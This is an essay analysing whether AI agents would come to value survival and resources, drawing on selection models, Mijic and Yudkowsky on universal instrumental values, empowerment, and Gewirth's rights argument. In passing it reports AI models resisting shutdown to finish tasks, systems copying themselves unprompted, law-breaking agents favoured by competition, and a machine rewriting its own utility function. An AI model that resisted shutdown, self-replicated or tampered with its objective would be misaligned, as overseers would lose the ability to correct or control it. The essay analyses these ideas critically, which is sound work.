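After 50 periods, about 60% of the careful agents and 0.5% of the careless ones remain. If the two kinds began in equal numbers, careful agents outnumber careless ones by about 117 to 1, whatever the agents want and whether or not any of them can reason.

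Careful agents can become the majority even if they are rare at the start. If only 10 agents in 1,000 were careful, about 6 careful and 5 careless ones would remain on average.

Copying can reverse the result. Suppose each careless agent that survives a period makes 0.2 copies of itself on average, while careful agents make none. The careless population then grows by a factor of 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 each period, so 1,000 careless agents become about 47,000 after 50 periods, while 1,000 careful agents shrink to about 605. Selection therefore favours kinds of agent that persist, and an individual's survival matters only as far as it helps its kind persist.

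In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich use the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents. None of these conditions requires goals or reasoning. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry calls selection a proven way of producing selfish creatures and thinks instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

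### Thrift without a reason for it

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up selection among language-model agents that had no way of knowing they were under selection. Each run had 20 agents that used the same model and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any question. In each of 25 rounds, every agent did the same sum with five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

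In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but every token the agent wrote cost 1 unit. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was reworded from that of one of the five most profitable survivors. A third condition had no money, and the researchers replaced two agents at random each round. Nobody told the agents about payments or bankruptcy, and the agents had no memory of earlier rounds.

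| | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| Random replacement | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

The changes under random replacement weren't statistically significant, but rewording alone may make prompts more elaborate, which could explain part of the rise in accuracy in the first market. Rewording can't explain the fall in token use in the second market. An agent in that market broke even at 100 tokens an answer, so one that used the first-round average of 309 would have gone bankrupt in its fifth round. In eight of the ten runs of the second market, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

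The population became more frugal although no agent had a reason to save. Selection shortened the answers because the market charged for length, and accuracy fell because the model's longer answers were usually more accurate. This wasn't resource preservation in the strict sense, because an agent that wanted correct answers would have kept writing out its working.

### Whether persisting is the only goal

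In *There is only one goal or drive*, a post on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, Freestone makes the much stronger claim that self-perpetuation is the final goal and everything else is a means to it. This reverses the usual account of instrumental convergence.

Freestone's example is a bacterium that lives inside the Hawaiian bobtail squid and glows when chemical signals indicate that many others are nearby. The glow hides the squid's outline from predators below, and the squid feeds the bacteria sugar. Freestone thinks the bacteria glow because it helps them survive, and that it would be backward to treat their survival as a by-product of glowing. He expects the same of machines, so a paperclip maker would make paperclips only if that helped it survive.

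Freestone argues that a thing can perpetuate itself without having any other goal, but must survive long enough to pursue any other goal it has. This makes survival necessary for other goals, but doesn't make it the agent's goal. The agent also needs to survive only until it has achieved its goal. In Freestone's own example, an AI destroys humanity while making paperclips, then stops because nobody is left to run the power stations. That AI would have pursued a goal that didn't help it survive.

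Freestone admits that his central principle, that things better at perpetuating themselves tend to do so, is tautological. He also doubts that anything, even a living creature, has goals in the strict sense. His claim is therefore best read as one about which behaviours last. Read that way, it is hard to dispute, but we can't infer from it what any particular agent values.

A commenter on the post pointed out that many people want sex without offspring. An AI that gets upgrades by satisfying its developers might likewise come to want satisfied developers and not care about upgrades. Freestone replied that if enough people separated sex from reproduction, humans would start to disappear. That is a prediction about population size, and the commenter could accept it without changing their view of what people want.

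Evolved creatures sometimes give up their lives. Boudry and Friederich mention social insects that die defending their hive and parents that risk death for their offspring. Suppose a gene leads a parent to die saving three offspring that would otherwise have died, and each has a one-half chance of carrying the gene. On average, the parent's death removes one carrier and saves 1.5, so the gene can spread. Biologists sometimes call such genes "selfish", but as Boudry and Friederich note, this metaphor doesn't imply that the animals are selfish.

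*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a LessWrong essay, defends a narrower claim about agents that "arise, persist, self-improve, and compete". It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maker is possible, but predicts that such agents will lose to rivals that value intelligence and keeping their options open. Unlike these rivals, the paperclip maker has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* makes a similar argument about the resources used to make the paperclips. If using those resources made an agent shrink by 1% relative to an initially equal rival in each period, it would be about 60% of its rival's size after 50 periods and less than 1% after 500.

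A patient paperclip maker could avoid most of this disadvantage by making no paperclips until the competition was over. Until then, it would only have to remember its goal, which might take very few resources. The essay acknowledges that an agent with a simple goal might also win early and shut out its rivals, but argues that keeping control would still take a lot of intelligence. One commenter doubted that competition favours intelligence at all, since ants are very successful, and vast numbers of simple, quickly changing agents might outcompete a few clever ones.

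### Many values instead of one

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) also begins with selection but doesn't conclude that evolved minds have a single goal. Living things must constantly rebuild their own parts or die. On his account, values began as a way of telling what helps this rebuilding from what threatens it. Evolution built this distinction into what Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, internal mechanisms that rule out a harmful action before it can kill the animal. For example, an animal spits out a berry because it tastes bitter. The taste stands in for the risk of poison, so the animal can protect its life without a concept of staying alive.

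Over time, evolution added many such mechanisms, including pain, thirst, fear, curiosity and attachment. Heylighen argues that they never combine into one utility function and often conflict. A very hungry person eats freely, but when less hungry remembers wanting to lose weight. Heylighen considers this inconsistency useful because competing values keep one another from going to extremes. It also lets priorities change quickly, as when the crack of a twig makes an animal flee from something it was approaching.

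This gives an evolutionary explanation for Thorstad's observation, in his own case, that an agent with several goals need not pursue money or power without limit. It also means two species can both be good at surviving while caring about quite different things.

Heylighen goes further and argues that an agent with one overriding goal couldn't be intelligent enough to take over the world. A chess game with 60 turns and about 30 possible moves at each has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, far too many to check. The real world has even more possibilities, and an agent that wanted to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider termites, sunspots and burrowing rodents, along with the side effects of each remedy. He thinks an agent needs a broad set of values to judge which possibilities deserve attention.

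This part of his case is less convincing. Chess programs have a single goal and play extremely well without checking every sequence of moves, because they can estimate which positions are promising. An agent could likewise overlook the termites and still notice someone reaching for its off switch.

According to Heylighen, today's language models have no drive to survive, because people select them for usefulness and data-centre staff maintain their power supply. Even if he is right, a model can resist shutdown to finish a task, which is one explanation for the results of the shutdown tests.

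### A machine that rewrites its own goal

Menezes (2016) argues in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* that we should attribute a desire to keep existing only to evolved minds. Their implicit goal is the persistence of their type, whereas a designed machine has whatever utility function its designer gives it.

His example is a puzzle in which a machine slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid until they are in order. If n is the number of steps taken so far, the utility is

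100 − n if the tiles are in order, and −n otherwise

In Menezes's example, the machine can solve the tile puzzle in two steps, for a score of 98. If it can also rewrite its utility function to give every arrangement of the tiles an infinite score, it can get a higher score than any solution would earn, without moving a tile. Menezes concludes that every designed superintelligence will eventually do this and become inert, since it will be able to defeat any safeguard its designer devises. Evolved superintelligences would continue to act, because selection would remove any that stopped trying to persist.

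Whether the machine would rewrite its function depends on which function it uses to judge the result. *Institutional AI* (2026) restates the standard argument for keeping a goal, in which an agent judges by its present goals. Under the original function, spending one step on the rewrite and then doing nothing scores −1, while solving the puzzle scores 98. A machine that judges by its present function will therefore solve the puzzle.

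Menezes's machine instead judges the result by the utility function it will have afterwards. Some systems might work like this, for example if they wanted a high reading on their own reward signal. But he applies the conclusion to any intelligent system with a utility function, which his argument doesn't support.

A machine that rewrote its scoring function might not become inert either. If it gave every state the same score, including being switched off, it would have no reason to protect itself. But if it gave itself the highest possible score for each hour it operated, it could raise its total by running longer, so it would have a reason to guard its power supply.

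Menezes adds that a designed superintelligence might start an evolutionary process before it managed to rewrite its function. Stronger safeguards would give it more time to start one, so he thinks protecting the function could make the machine more dangerous. This argument depends on his claim that the machine would become inert once it rewrote its function.

### When people do the selecting

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies gradient descent as the most prominent selection pressure on today's AI systems. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its score on a training objective, whether or not the adjustments help the system last.

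Selection among humans may still have affected these systems indirectly. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models in their grid simulation learned survival strategies from human writing, which reflects habits of thought that evolution refined. Some of their models gave up resources for the group or put reproduction ahead of their own safety, so they may have learned more than self-preservation from that writing.

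People also decide which models to copy and which to withdraw. Boudry and Friederich compare this to the domestication of dogs, in which breeders often killed aggressive animals or kept them from reproducing. Suppose that in each period developers permanently withdraw 10% of the agents that resist shutdown, but only 1% of those that comply. After 50 periods, the agents that let people switch them off have a 117-to-1 advantage.

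Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects competition to favour less scrupulous agents. Companies and armies under pressure may adopt an agent that will break the law when it can get away with it, because it has more options than one that never will. Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks defines selection broadly enough to include dog breeding, but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. They agree that AI systems could be very dangerous if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources.

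In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry likewise distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where they don't. They worry more than Boudry does that ecosystem scenarios are close. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they point to AI systems that have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, though they acknowledge that evolution didn't produce this ability. They also doubt that breeding is safe, because breeders can test only how a system behaves and may miss rare failures. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, respond that regulators would first need a reproducible way to tell when a system has become able to evolve.

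### Populations and single agents

Selection can favour persistence only if agents differ in ways that affect their chances of ending. When some agents end, these differences are enough to sort an existing group. If a hundred designers each built a superintelligence and ninety-nine of the machines became inert, as Menezes predicts, the one still working would be the one that had kept its goal. But more elaborate ways of surviving can build up over generations only if agents also pass on their traits.

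The argument therefore applies only to populations with variation, inheritance and loss. We can't use it to predict what a single machine that is never copied will do. Omohundro's chess robot would resist the first attempt to unplug it, even though it has no ancestors that survived by avoiding the off switch.

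## The proposal to turn common means into common ends

Reasoning and natural selection can both produce agents that protect themselves and conserve resources, but neither makes every agent value survival or thrift for its own sake. In 2008, Roko Mijic proposed that agents should deliberately adopt as final goals whatever a large majority of agents would seek as means. He gave creativity as one example of these universal instrumental values.

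Mijic thought values based on common instrumental goals would be less arbitrary than human values. The philosopher William Frankena had listed many things that people value for their own sake, including health, happiness, truth and wisdom. An alien or a machine might care about none of them, but nearly any agent would want free energy, whatever its goals.

Mijic's proposal was an attempt to formalise transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. He did not want anyone to build the proposal into a powerful AI, because he thought relying on new philosophy for such a system would be far too dangerous. He thought its designers should try to give it the values people already have.

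### Similar proposals

Richard Hollerith's "goal system zero" gives an agent two goals. The first is to make itself more secure and robust, probably by sending machines out from Earth in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light. The second is to improve its model of reality, mainly through physics and cosmology. These goals cover all the preparation an agent might do for a very long project, but the system doesn't include a project to prepare for.

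Suppose an agent knows that it will receive its final goal in a hundred years, but doesn't know what the goal will be. Until then it should do roughly what Hollerith describes, since security and knowledge would help with almost any goal. Hollerith's agent never receives a final goal, so it keeps preparing indefinitely.

In *God's Utility Function*, Tim Tyler takes up the biologist Richard Dawkins's question of what a divine engineer would have been trying to maximise in designing living creatures. Dawkins answered that it was the survival of DNA, while Tyler answers that it was the production of entropy. Trees, for example, grow tall to reach sunlight first, then turn it into waste heat as they use it. Tyler prefers his answer because it explains roughly what Dawkins's does and also covers flames and crystals.

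Entropy production as a final goal would be hard to reconcile with thrift. Tyler notes that organisms store fat and other reserves against future shortages, but on his account they save fuel only to burn more of it in the end. An agent that valued entropy for its own sake would also be indifferent between running a library and burning it down if both produced the same amount of entropy.

Tyler was mainly describing what living things do. He thought his idea was much the same as Hollerith's and Mijic's, except that Mijic turned means into ends. Others have treated a physical tendency as something people should promote. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* quotes the principles of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants faster technological progress. Its supporters aim to follow the "will of the universe" towards civilisations that extract more free energy. But the universe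 has no will, and the existence of a physical tendency doesn't give anyone a reason to promote it.

In *Benevolence*, Stefan Pernar argues that people enjoy food because ancestors who didn't enjoy it failed to survive the winter, and that "good" in general is whatever selection has preserved. A machine that understood this might interpret the instruction "do good" as "increase fitness". Pernar accepts that it could then turn all the matter it could reach into computing hardware. To prevent this, he rewrites the goal so that the machine minimises involuntary human suffering and rewards any suffering that helps someone grow. That seems a much better goal, but Pernar had to add the concern for humans himself rather than derive it from fitness.

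He later suggested a shorter goal, "ensure continued co-existence". He argued that a utility function is irrational if following it eventually leaves the agent unable to produce more utility, and that this goal seems to be the only one that avoids this. But an agent may not want unlimited utility. Someone who wants to finish one book isn't irrational just because they will stop writing afterwards. The goal also doesn't specify who should co-exist with whom.

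### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered Mijic in an August 2008 essay. He first objected that no action is useful to every possible agent. Nearly every agent would press a green button that supplies free energy, for example, but a mind could exist whose only goal was never to press it. Changing the claim from "all agents" to "most agents" avoids this objection, but somebody then has to decide how much weight each possible mind gets. The mathematical models of survival face the same difficulty.

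He then considered how an agent would behave if it had only these values. Travel, for example, is useful to almost everyone, since people drive to get chocolate, attend dinner parties and buy more cars. An agent that adopted travel as a final goal and gave up the reasons for travelling would drive around with no destination.

Mijic presumably didn't want to include driving, but Yudkowsky pointed out that Mijic had given no procedure that would accept creativity and reject driving. He suspected that Mijic had thought only of candidates that people already find attractive. One commenter suggested a less attractive candidate, destroying every agent with different goals, which looks useful to nearly everyone. Another replied that it rarely is, because an agent has so much to lose by fighting. That is a reasonable account of why animals don't do it more often, but it would make the wrongness of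 killing depend on how much the killer stood to lose.

Yudkowsky objected mainly to the reason for adopting such values. He had invented creatures called Pebblesorters, who care only that heaps contain a prime number of pebbles. Learning that 91 is 7 × 13 gives them a decisive reason to object to a heap of 91. The fact is objective, but it has no effect on anyone who doesn't care about primes. The number of agents that find travel useful is also objective, once someone has fixed the weights and decided what counts as travel. But it matters only to those who already care whether a goal is widely shared, so a paperclip maker could learn this number and go on making paperclips.

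Health is equally objective by this standard, because once it is precisely defined, there is one right answer to how much of it there is in a particular place. Yudkowsky thought Mijic had not escaped human values at all, because wanting a moral argument to persuade everyone is itself an evolved human instinct.

Mijic replied that Yudkowsky had set an impossible test, in which a moral theory is objectively right only if every possible computer program would accept it. No theory could pass, because someone can easily write a program that outputs "I disagree" in response to everything. Mijic thought that other criteria, "rooted in reality itself", might still mark out some values as special.

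This is a fair point about the word "objective", since a program that rejects every proof in arithmetic does not refute any of them. But the point doesn't help universal instrumental values much, because they were supposed to be special in that so many agents would seek them. If it doesn't matter whether other minds accept a value, it is hard to see why it should matter how many find it useful.

After long thought, Mijic agreed that the criticism was largely correct. He wrote that finding universality compelling is itself a preference, which an agent can in principle reject. He now called the concept of objective morality "nonsense". He thought some notion of an objectively canonical set of values could probably survive, "but quite frankly, who cares?" He still considered the exercise worthwhile because it had spelled out an attitude common among transhumanists, which he called "techno-worship",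 and so exposed it to the same criticism.

Another commenter tried to repair the proposal by defining an action as moral if most agents who accept this definition consider it moral. Agents who accept it cannot keep disagreeing about what is moral once they know one another's views. But they could agree on anything, so torture would be moral under this definition if most of them believed it was.

### Whose survival?

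A further problem for anyone who cares about universality is that two agents can seek the same means without wanting the same outcome. Suppose a chess robot and a paperclip machine both need the last charged battery. Each wants the battery for itself, so they want different outcomes. The value is indexed, meaning that it refers to whoever holds it. Self-preservation is also indexed, since my wish to survive is not a wish that you survive.

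A commenter called Carl had objected to Mijic with the example of two agents, X, which wants as much suffering as possible, and Y, which wants as much pleasure as possible. Each would like agents that share its goals to gain abilities, but might prefer a world in which everybody was weaker if that served its goal better. Mijic answered that he had meant each agent "considered in isolation". X and Y do follow the same rule in isolation, which is to become more capable, but following it brings them into conflict when they share a world.

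The argument from usefulness gives each agent a reason to value its own survival, but it doesn't support valuing every agent's survival. If X would achieve more with Y gone, Y's survival is useful to Y but not to X. Whether X has some other reason to let Y live depends on what the two could gain by cooperating.

A wider idea of the self would help a little. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) describes agency as not essentially a drive for self-preservation at any cost, at least if "self" is understood narrowly. An agent that counted its family or community as part of itself would care about their survival too. But X has no obvious reason to count Y as part of itself.

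Means are also worth having only while they serve an end. Yudkowsky's shopper had no use for car keys once the chocolate was gone. By contrast, a delivery robot that valued charge for its own sake would keep guarding its battery even after its last trip.

In *Lost Purposes*, Yudkowsky suggests that individuals seldom lose track of plans they made themselves, but that organisations do so more often because they can reward only what they can measure now. He gives the example of a Soviet factory that exceeded its quota by making large numbers of tiny shoes, and another that reported pieces of cut leather as shoes. The quota was a means of keeping people's feet warm, and it stopped working once the factories had a reason to meet it for its own sake. The comparison with a single agent is loose, because the purposes the managers lost sight of were other people's, not their own.

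A means is derivative because it gets its value from the end it serves. As Yudkowsky puts it, "There is no expected utility without utility." Pei Wang's *A General Theory of Intelligence* similarly distinguishes a system's original goals, which come from outside the system, from its derivative ones.

Mijic wanted agents to take all their final goals from the list of common means. Such agents would gather energy to survive and survive to gather energy, which involves no contradiction. But energy seemed important because it was useful for many other goals, which these agents would not have.

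### Counting the steel twice

A less extreme version of the proposal lets an agent keep its old goals and add the common means to them. Yudkowsky objects that this counts the same value twice.

Suppose a machine values only paperclips and has 100 units of steel, each of which it can turn into one paperclip. A stored unit of steel is worth one paperclip to the machine because it expects to make one from it. Making the paperclip uses up the steel, so the machine counts the value once.

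Now suppose the machine also values unused steel for its own sake, at 1.2 clips a unit. Its utility is

paperclips + 1.2 × unused steel

| Steel used | Paperclips made | Value of unused steel | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| 50 | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Every clip the machine makes lowers its utility by 0.2, so it makes none. If it already had clips and could melt them down without losing metal, it would. The machine started saving steel because it was useful for making paperclips, and it ends up with 100 units of steel and no paperclips.

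Even a lower value for steel can reduce the number of clips the machine makes. At 0.5 clips a unit, the machine gains by turning steel into clips and uses all 100 units. But suppose it must choose between two plans for its last day. One would produce 60 clips and leave no steel, and the other would produce 30 clips and leave 70 units that nobody will ever use. The plans score 60 and 65, so the machine chooses the second and makes half as many clips as it could have. However little the machine values steel for its own sake, enough leftover steel will outweigh some number of clips.

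The same thing can happen with survival. Suppose a rescue robot wants only to save lives and expects to save three more people if it stays in service. It comes to a fire where it could save five people but would be destroyed. It goes in, because five is more than three. Its only reason to survive was to save those three people later. If it also valued its own survival as much as four lives, staying outside would count as seven lives (three plus four), and it would let the five people die.

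### The case for valuing means directly

Some means do seem to have become ends. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* says this happened to human emotions in general. Evolution favoured whatever helped genes to spread, and people came to want many of those things for their own sake. People really do value love and curiosity, even though these feelings evolved because they helped human ancestors reproduce. An agent's final goals have to come from somewhere, and usefulness is not obviously a worse origin than any other.

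But when a common means became an end in humans, it did not become one that all agents must share. Any agent has to divide its time between looking for better methods and using the best one it has. Humans do this partly through boredom, which makes them keep wanting new experiences. Yudkowsky expects that a paperclip maker would instead put a lot of effort into research at the beginning, do less as the discoveries became less valuable, and then repeat its best method forever without getting bored. He adds that human boredom isn't even the most efficient way to explore.

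Humans came to value these things because natural selection favored creatures whose tastes happened to help them survive and reproduce, not because anyone reasoned that useful things must be valuable in themselves. Human history is therefore evidence that an agent can value something that began as a means for its own sake, but not that it ought to.

A better argument is that valuing useful things for their own sake saves an agent time. Someone who enjoys fatty food will eat enough calories without knowing what a calorie is. An agent that had to work out from its final goal how useful each meal, friendship or spare battery was would have little time for anything else.

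Suppose it takes an agent 5 units of effort to work out whether saving a resource would help in a particular case. A rule of always saving takes no effort to apply, but it is wrong in 2% of cases, and the agent loses 100 units with each mistake. Following the rule therefore loses 2 units per decision on average, which is 3 fewer than working out each case. If the world changes and the rule is wrong in 10% of cases, the agent loses 10 units per decision by following it and should go back to working out each case.

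An agent that saves out of habit can notice when saving stops working, whereas one that values saving for its own sake would not see the new results as failures, because it got what it wanted. Since thinking takes time and effort, an agent has good reason to rely on proven means without checking them every time, but it doesn't need to make them final goals. The argument for making them final goals is stronger for creatures that can't check, such as Heylighen's animal that spits out bitter berries. But fixed tastes can also do harm, as when people with plenty of food eat more fat than is good for them.

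An agent may also gain by letting others see that it has a particular final goal. In Miller and colleagues' example, others can see that the agent hates any share below $80. But this is a reason to adopt whichever goal influences others in the way that most benefits the agent, and it doesn't favor survival or thrift in particular.

*Paperclips can't fight back*, a LessWrong essay, suggests a different benefit. A competent paperclip maker would expect unpredictable threats from nature or rivals. Paperclips can't respond to such threats, so it would spread flexible intelligence through its territory. Because signals can't travel faster than light, a central mind would often respond too late, and each region would need a mind that could act alone. These minds would diverge as they adapted to local conditions. Many possible final goals would therefore lead to a universe full of diverse individuals,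 which some people want for its own sake.

Commenters on the essay were not much reassured, since the minds might feel nothing, or might live in constant torment if that made the paperclips more secure. The essay's author replied that evolution was not guided by human values either, yet it produced people, who matter. That is true, but it concerns how observers should judge the result. The paperclip maker would still value the minds only as guards. If it ever became sure that no threats remained, it would have a reason to turn the minds into paperclips.

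### Keeping options open as an objective

Engineers have built a version of Mijic's idea, though without his claim that everyone ought to adopt it. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over what it will later observe, and they returned to it in *Keep your options open* (2008). According to *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019), they wanted to know whether an organism could have a local utility function that made its survival possible. An organism can't calculate how every step will affect its lifetime, but it may be able to tell whether a step leaves it with more or fewer options.

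*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) aims to give an agent a motivation of its own, which could be a step towards more complex behaviour. The agent needs no outside reward. It prefers situations in which its actions have more effect on what its sensors will register.

The measure comes from information theory. Engineers think of a telephone line as a channel that carries a signal from a sender to a receiver, and its capacity is the most information it can reliably carry. Empowerment treats the agent's actions as the signal and its later observations as what arrives. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) defines it as the capacity of that channel. Let A be a sequence of actions starting now and O the observation at some later time. Then

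Empowerment = max I(A; O)

where the maximum is over all the ways the agent could distribute its choices among the available actions. The term I(A; O) is the mutual information, the average number of bits that the observation reveals about the actions:

I(A; O) = Σ p(a) P(o | a) log₂ [P(o | a) / P(o)]

Here p(a) is the probability that the agent chooses a, P(o | a) is the probability that it then observes o, and P(o) is the overall probability of o. The sum runs over every pair of an action and an observation. If each action can lead to only one observation, the formula reduces to log₂ of the number of different observations the agent can bring about.

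Take the earlier example of an agent that can turn left and shut down permanently, or turn right to a junction that leads to a workshop, a library and a garden. Suppose it can also wait at the junction, but can never leave a room once it enters. Its one-step empowerment in each place is as follows.

| Where the agent is | What it could observe one step later | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | One thing | 0 bits |
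| At the junction | The junction or any of the three rooms | 2 bits |
| In a room | That room | 0 bits |

An agent that maximises empowerment turns right, just as most patient agents with other goals would. Unreliable controls would reduce its empowerment. If a different junction had only two doors, and each command worked nine times out of ten and otherwise opened the wrong door, the agent's empowerment would be about 0.53 bits instead of 1. If the commands worked only half the time, it would be zero, because the agent's choice of command would have no effect on which door was likely to open.

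So empowerment favours survival and control, even though its definition refers to neither. The survey compares it to wealth, since a rich person can do more things than a poor one. Empowerment also avoids one problem with the power measure of Turner and colleagues, which requires choosing a distribution of goals to average over.

At the junction, however, an agent that wants to be in the library goes there. The empowerment maximiser stays at the junction for ever, because entering any room would reduce its empowerment from 2 bits to zero. Like Yudkowsky's driver, it has no destination, but it never even sets off. The measure assigns zero to all three rooms, however happy someone might be in one of them, and it also assigns zero to being shut down or dead.

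The result also depends on how far ahead the agent looks, which a designer has to choose. At the start of the fork, the agent can bring about two observations in one step, which gives 1 bit, and five in two steps, which gives about 2.3 bits.

The designer also has to choose the sensors, and these determine which outcomes count as different. Suppose one room has a panel of ten lights, each with its own switch, and another has a bench where the agent can make any one of four medicines. The lights can form 1,024 patterns, so the panel gives 10 bits and the bench gives 2. An agent that could see every light would prefer the panel. The same problem arose for counts of goals in Thorstad's Dreamland.

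Empowerment is also relative to an agent, so two agents that each maximise their own can still want the same battery, and each may gain control by taking it from the other. A designer could instead build a machine that maximises the empowerment of the person it serves. This would at least direct its efforts towards someone else, but the designer would have to choose that person. If the person wanted to spend the rest of her life in the library, the machine would still have a reason to keep her at the junction, where she has more options.

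## Rights and cooperation among agents with common needs

Even if every agent valued its own survival, a chess robot and a paperclip machine would each still want the last charged battery for itself. Philosophers have offered two kinds of reason for agents to respect one another's needs. Some argue that an agent contradicts itself if it claims what it needs while denying the same claim to others. Others argue that agents with the same needs do better if they agree to leave one another alone.

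### From acting for a purpose to having rights

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth developed the argument from consistency in *Reason and Morality* (1978). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, he starts with someone who acts voluntarily for a purpose. That person must think the purpose worth achieving, but needn't think it moral or even wise. A burglar thinks this about burglary. The argument then runs as follows:

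1. I act for a purpose that I regard as good, in the sense of worth achieving.
2. I can't succeed in my purposes generally without freedom and well-being, so I must regard both as necessary goods.
3. I must therefore hold that I have a right to them, which means that others ought not to take them from me.
4. My ground for claiming this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
5. Every other agent has the same ground, so I must accept that all agents have the right.

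For Gewirth, freedom means controlling one's behaviour by one's own unforced choice, and well-being has three levels. The basic level includes life, health and food. The next covers keeping the abilities one already has, which theft and broken promises can damage. The highest covers whatever expands those abilities, such as education and wealth. His necessary goods therefore include surviving, preserving resources and acquiring more.

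He calls the conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires each agent to respect its own freedom and well-being and those of everyone its actions affect. An agent must also help those who can't secure these goods for themselves, if it can do so without a comparable loss. When rights conflict, the more necessary good comes first, so someone should ruin their clothes to save a drowning child. The principle wouldn't settle which machine gets the last battery if both need it equally, but it would forbid either from destroying the other to get it.

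Gewirth concludes only that every rational agent must hold that all agents have these rights, which does not establish that they do. That would still be a remarkable result, because it would give agents with unrelated goals a shared principle.

The second step has exceptions, such as an agent whose only purpose is to end itself. But the main dispute is about the third step, which infers that others owe me something because I need it.

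### The step from needing to claiming

Replying to critics in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth defends the third step by asking what happens if an agent rejects it. Suppose I accept that I must have freedom and well-being but deny that I have a right to them. I then deny that others ought to leave them alone, so I accept that others may take them away. But this means accepting that I may go without them, which contradicts my premise that I must have them.

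The obvious reply is that the two statements don't conflict. As notes from Pomona College point out, I can think that I must have something and also that someone else may refuse to give it to me. A chess player can think that she must keep her queen, meaning that she needs it to win, and also know that her opponent may capture it, meaning that the rules allow it.

The philosopher Martin Golding had raised a similar objection. Gewirth answers that "must" and "may" both express the agent's own practical standpoint, where the standard is what the agent needs to act. By that standard, the agent can't be indifferent to interference. This restores the contradiction but weakens the prohibition. If the standard is the chess player's own need, "you may not take my queen" means only that losing it would be bad for her, and her opponent can agree and take it anyway.

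Bernard Williams wrote that one agent's reasons are "not in themselves reasons for another's doing anything" (quoted in Beyleveld, *Williams' False Dilemma*). He added that an agent needn't choose between permitting interference and forbidding it, because it could want others to leave it alone without laying down any rule. He also asked why, if wanting were enough to ground a right, agents shouldn't claim a right to the success of all their projects.

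Gewirth argued that even someone who rejects morality will think "I ought to do this" about the only act that can save their life. On his view, they must then think that they ought to be free to do it, and therefore that others ought not to stop them. But the first "ought" is advice to the agent, and such advice needn't place a demand on anyone else. For example, a chess player ought to defend her queen, but it doesn't follow that her opponent ought not to attack it.

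Defenders say critics have attacked a simplified version of the argument. *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights* makes this complaint about Williams in particular, and Beyleveld develops it in detail. On his account, the argument starts from a requirement of reason, not from what an agent wants. Anyone with a purpose must take the necessary means or give up the purpose, or else they haven't understood what acting is. Albert must therefore defend the conditions of his own agency because he is an agent, and Brenda must defend hers for the same reason. Beyleveld concludes that Albert must treat Brenda's will as the authority over what happens to her, so he can't consistently interfere.

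Albert should certainly accept that Brenda has as good a reason to defend herself as he has to defend himself, but this doesn't settle whether he must let her succeed. Beyleveld considers the objection that an earthquake could also make it impossible for Brenda to defend herself, and Albert would then just stop thinking that she ought to. He replies that deliberate interference is different because Albert would be setting his will above hers. Albert would indeed be doing that, but if he is amoral, he has accepted only that Brenda's will determines what she should do, and he can accept that without letting it determine what he should do.

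Bauhn (2024), in *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights*, tries to narrow the gap between prudence and morality. Prudent people know that their purposes may change, so they protect their general ability to act and not just the tools for today's project. This explains why someone might value health above a personal trainer. Bauhn thinks prudent people will come to see themselves as agents like any other, and that recognising everyone's rights is then a small step. The argument applies less well to an agent that guards its final goal against change, since it doesn't expect to have new purposes. An agent can also know that it is one of many and still favour itself. Bauhn accepts that taking an interest in other agents isn't enough, since a prudent agent might study them to manipulate them.

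### A moral theorem for machines

Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, hopes to bind machines to an ethical principle by proof, just as mathematicians have proved that no machine can square the circle with ruler and compass, whatever its abilities or goals. He uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean machines at least as capable as people of acting for purposes and reasoning about consequences. Such machines would meet Gewirth's premises whatever they were trying to maximise. Kornai treats freedom and well-being as a subset of the drives that Omohundro and Bostrom list, and thinks Gewirth makes a stronger case for them by arguing that they are necessary for all action.

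His plan depends on an extremely reliable proof. He estimates that safety requires an error rate of at most one in 10⁶⁴ logical operations. For comparison, he describes three errors that went unnoticed in at most three million published mathematics and physics papers, a rate of at least one per million. He therefore wants a proof simple enough for people to trust and formal enough for a computer to check.

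Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) produced a computer-checked version of Gewirth's argument in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*. To make the argument valid, they had to add premises that Gewirth had left unstated. One is that if an agent must regard something as good, there is an obligation to bring it about where possible. The formula specifies whose good it is but not who has the obligation, so anyone who accepts it has already accepted that one agent's need can create a duty for others, which is what Williams denied.

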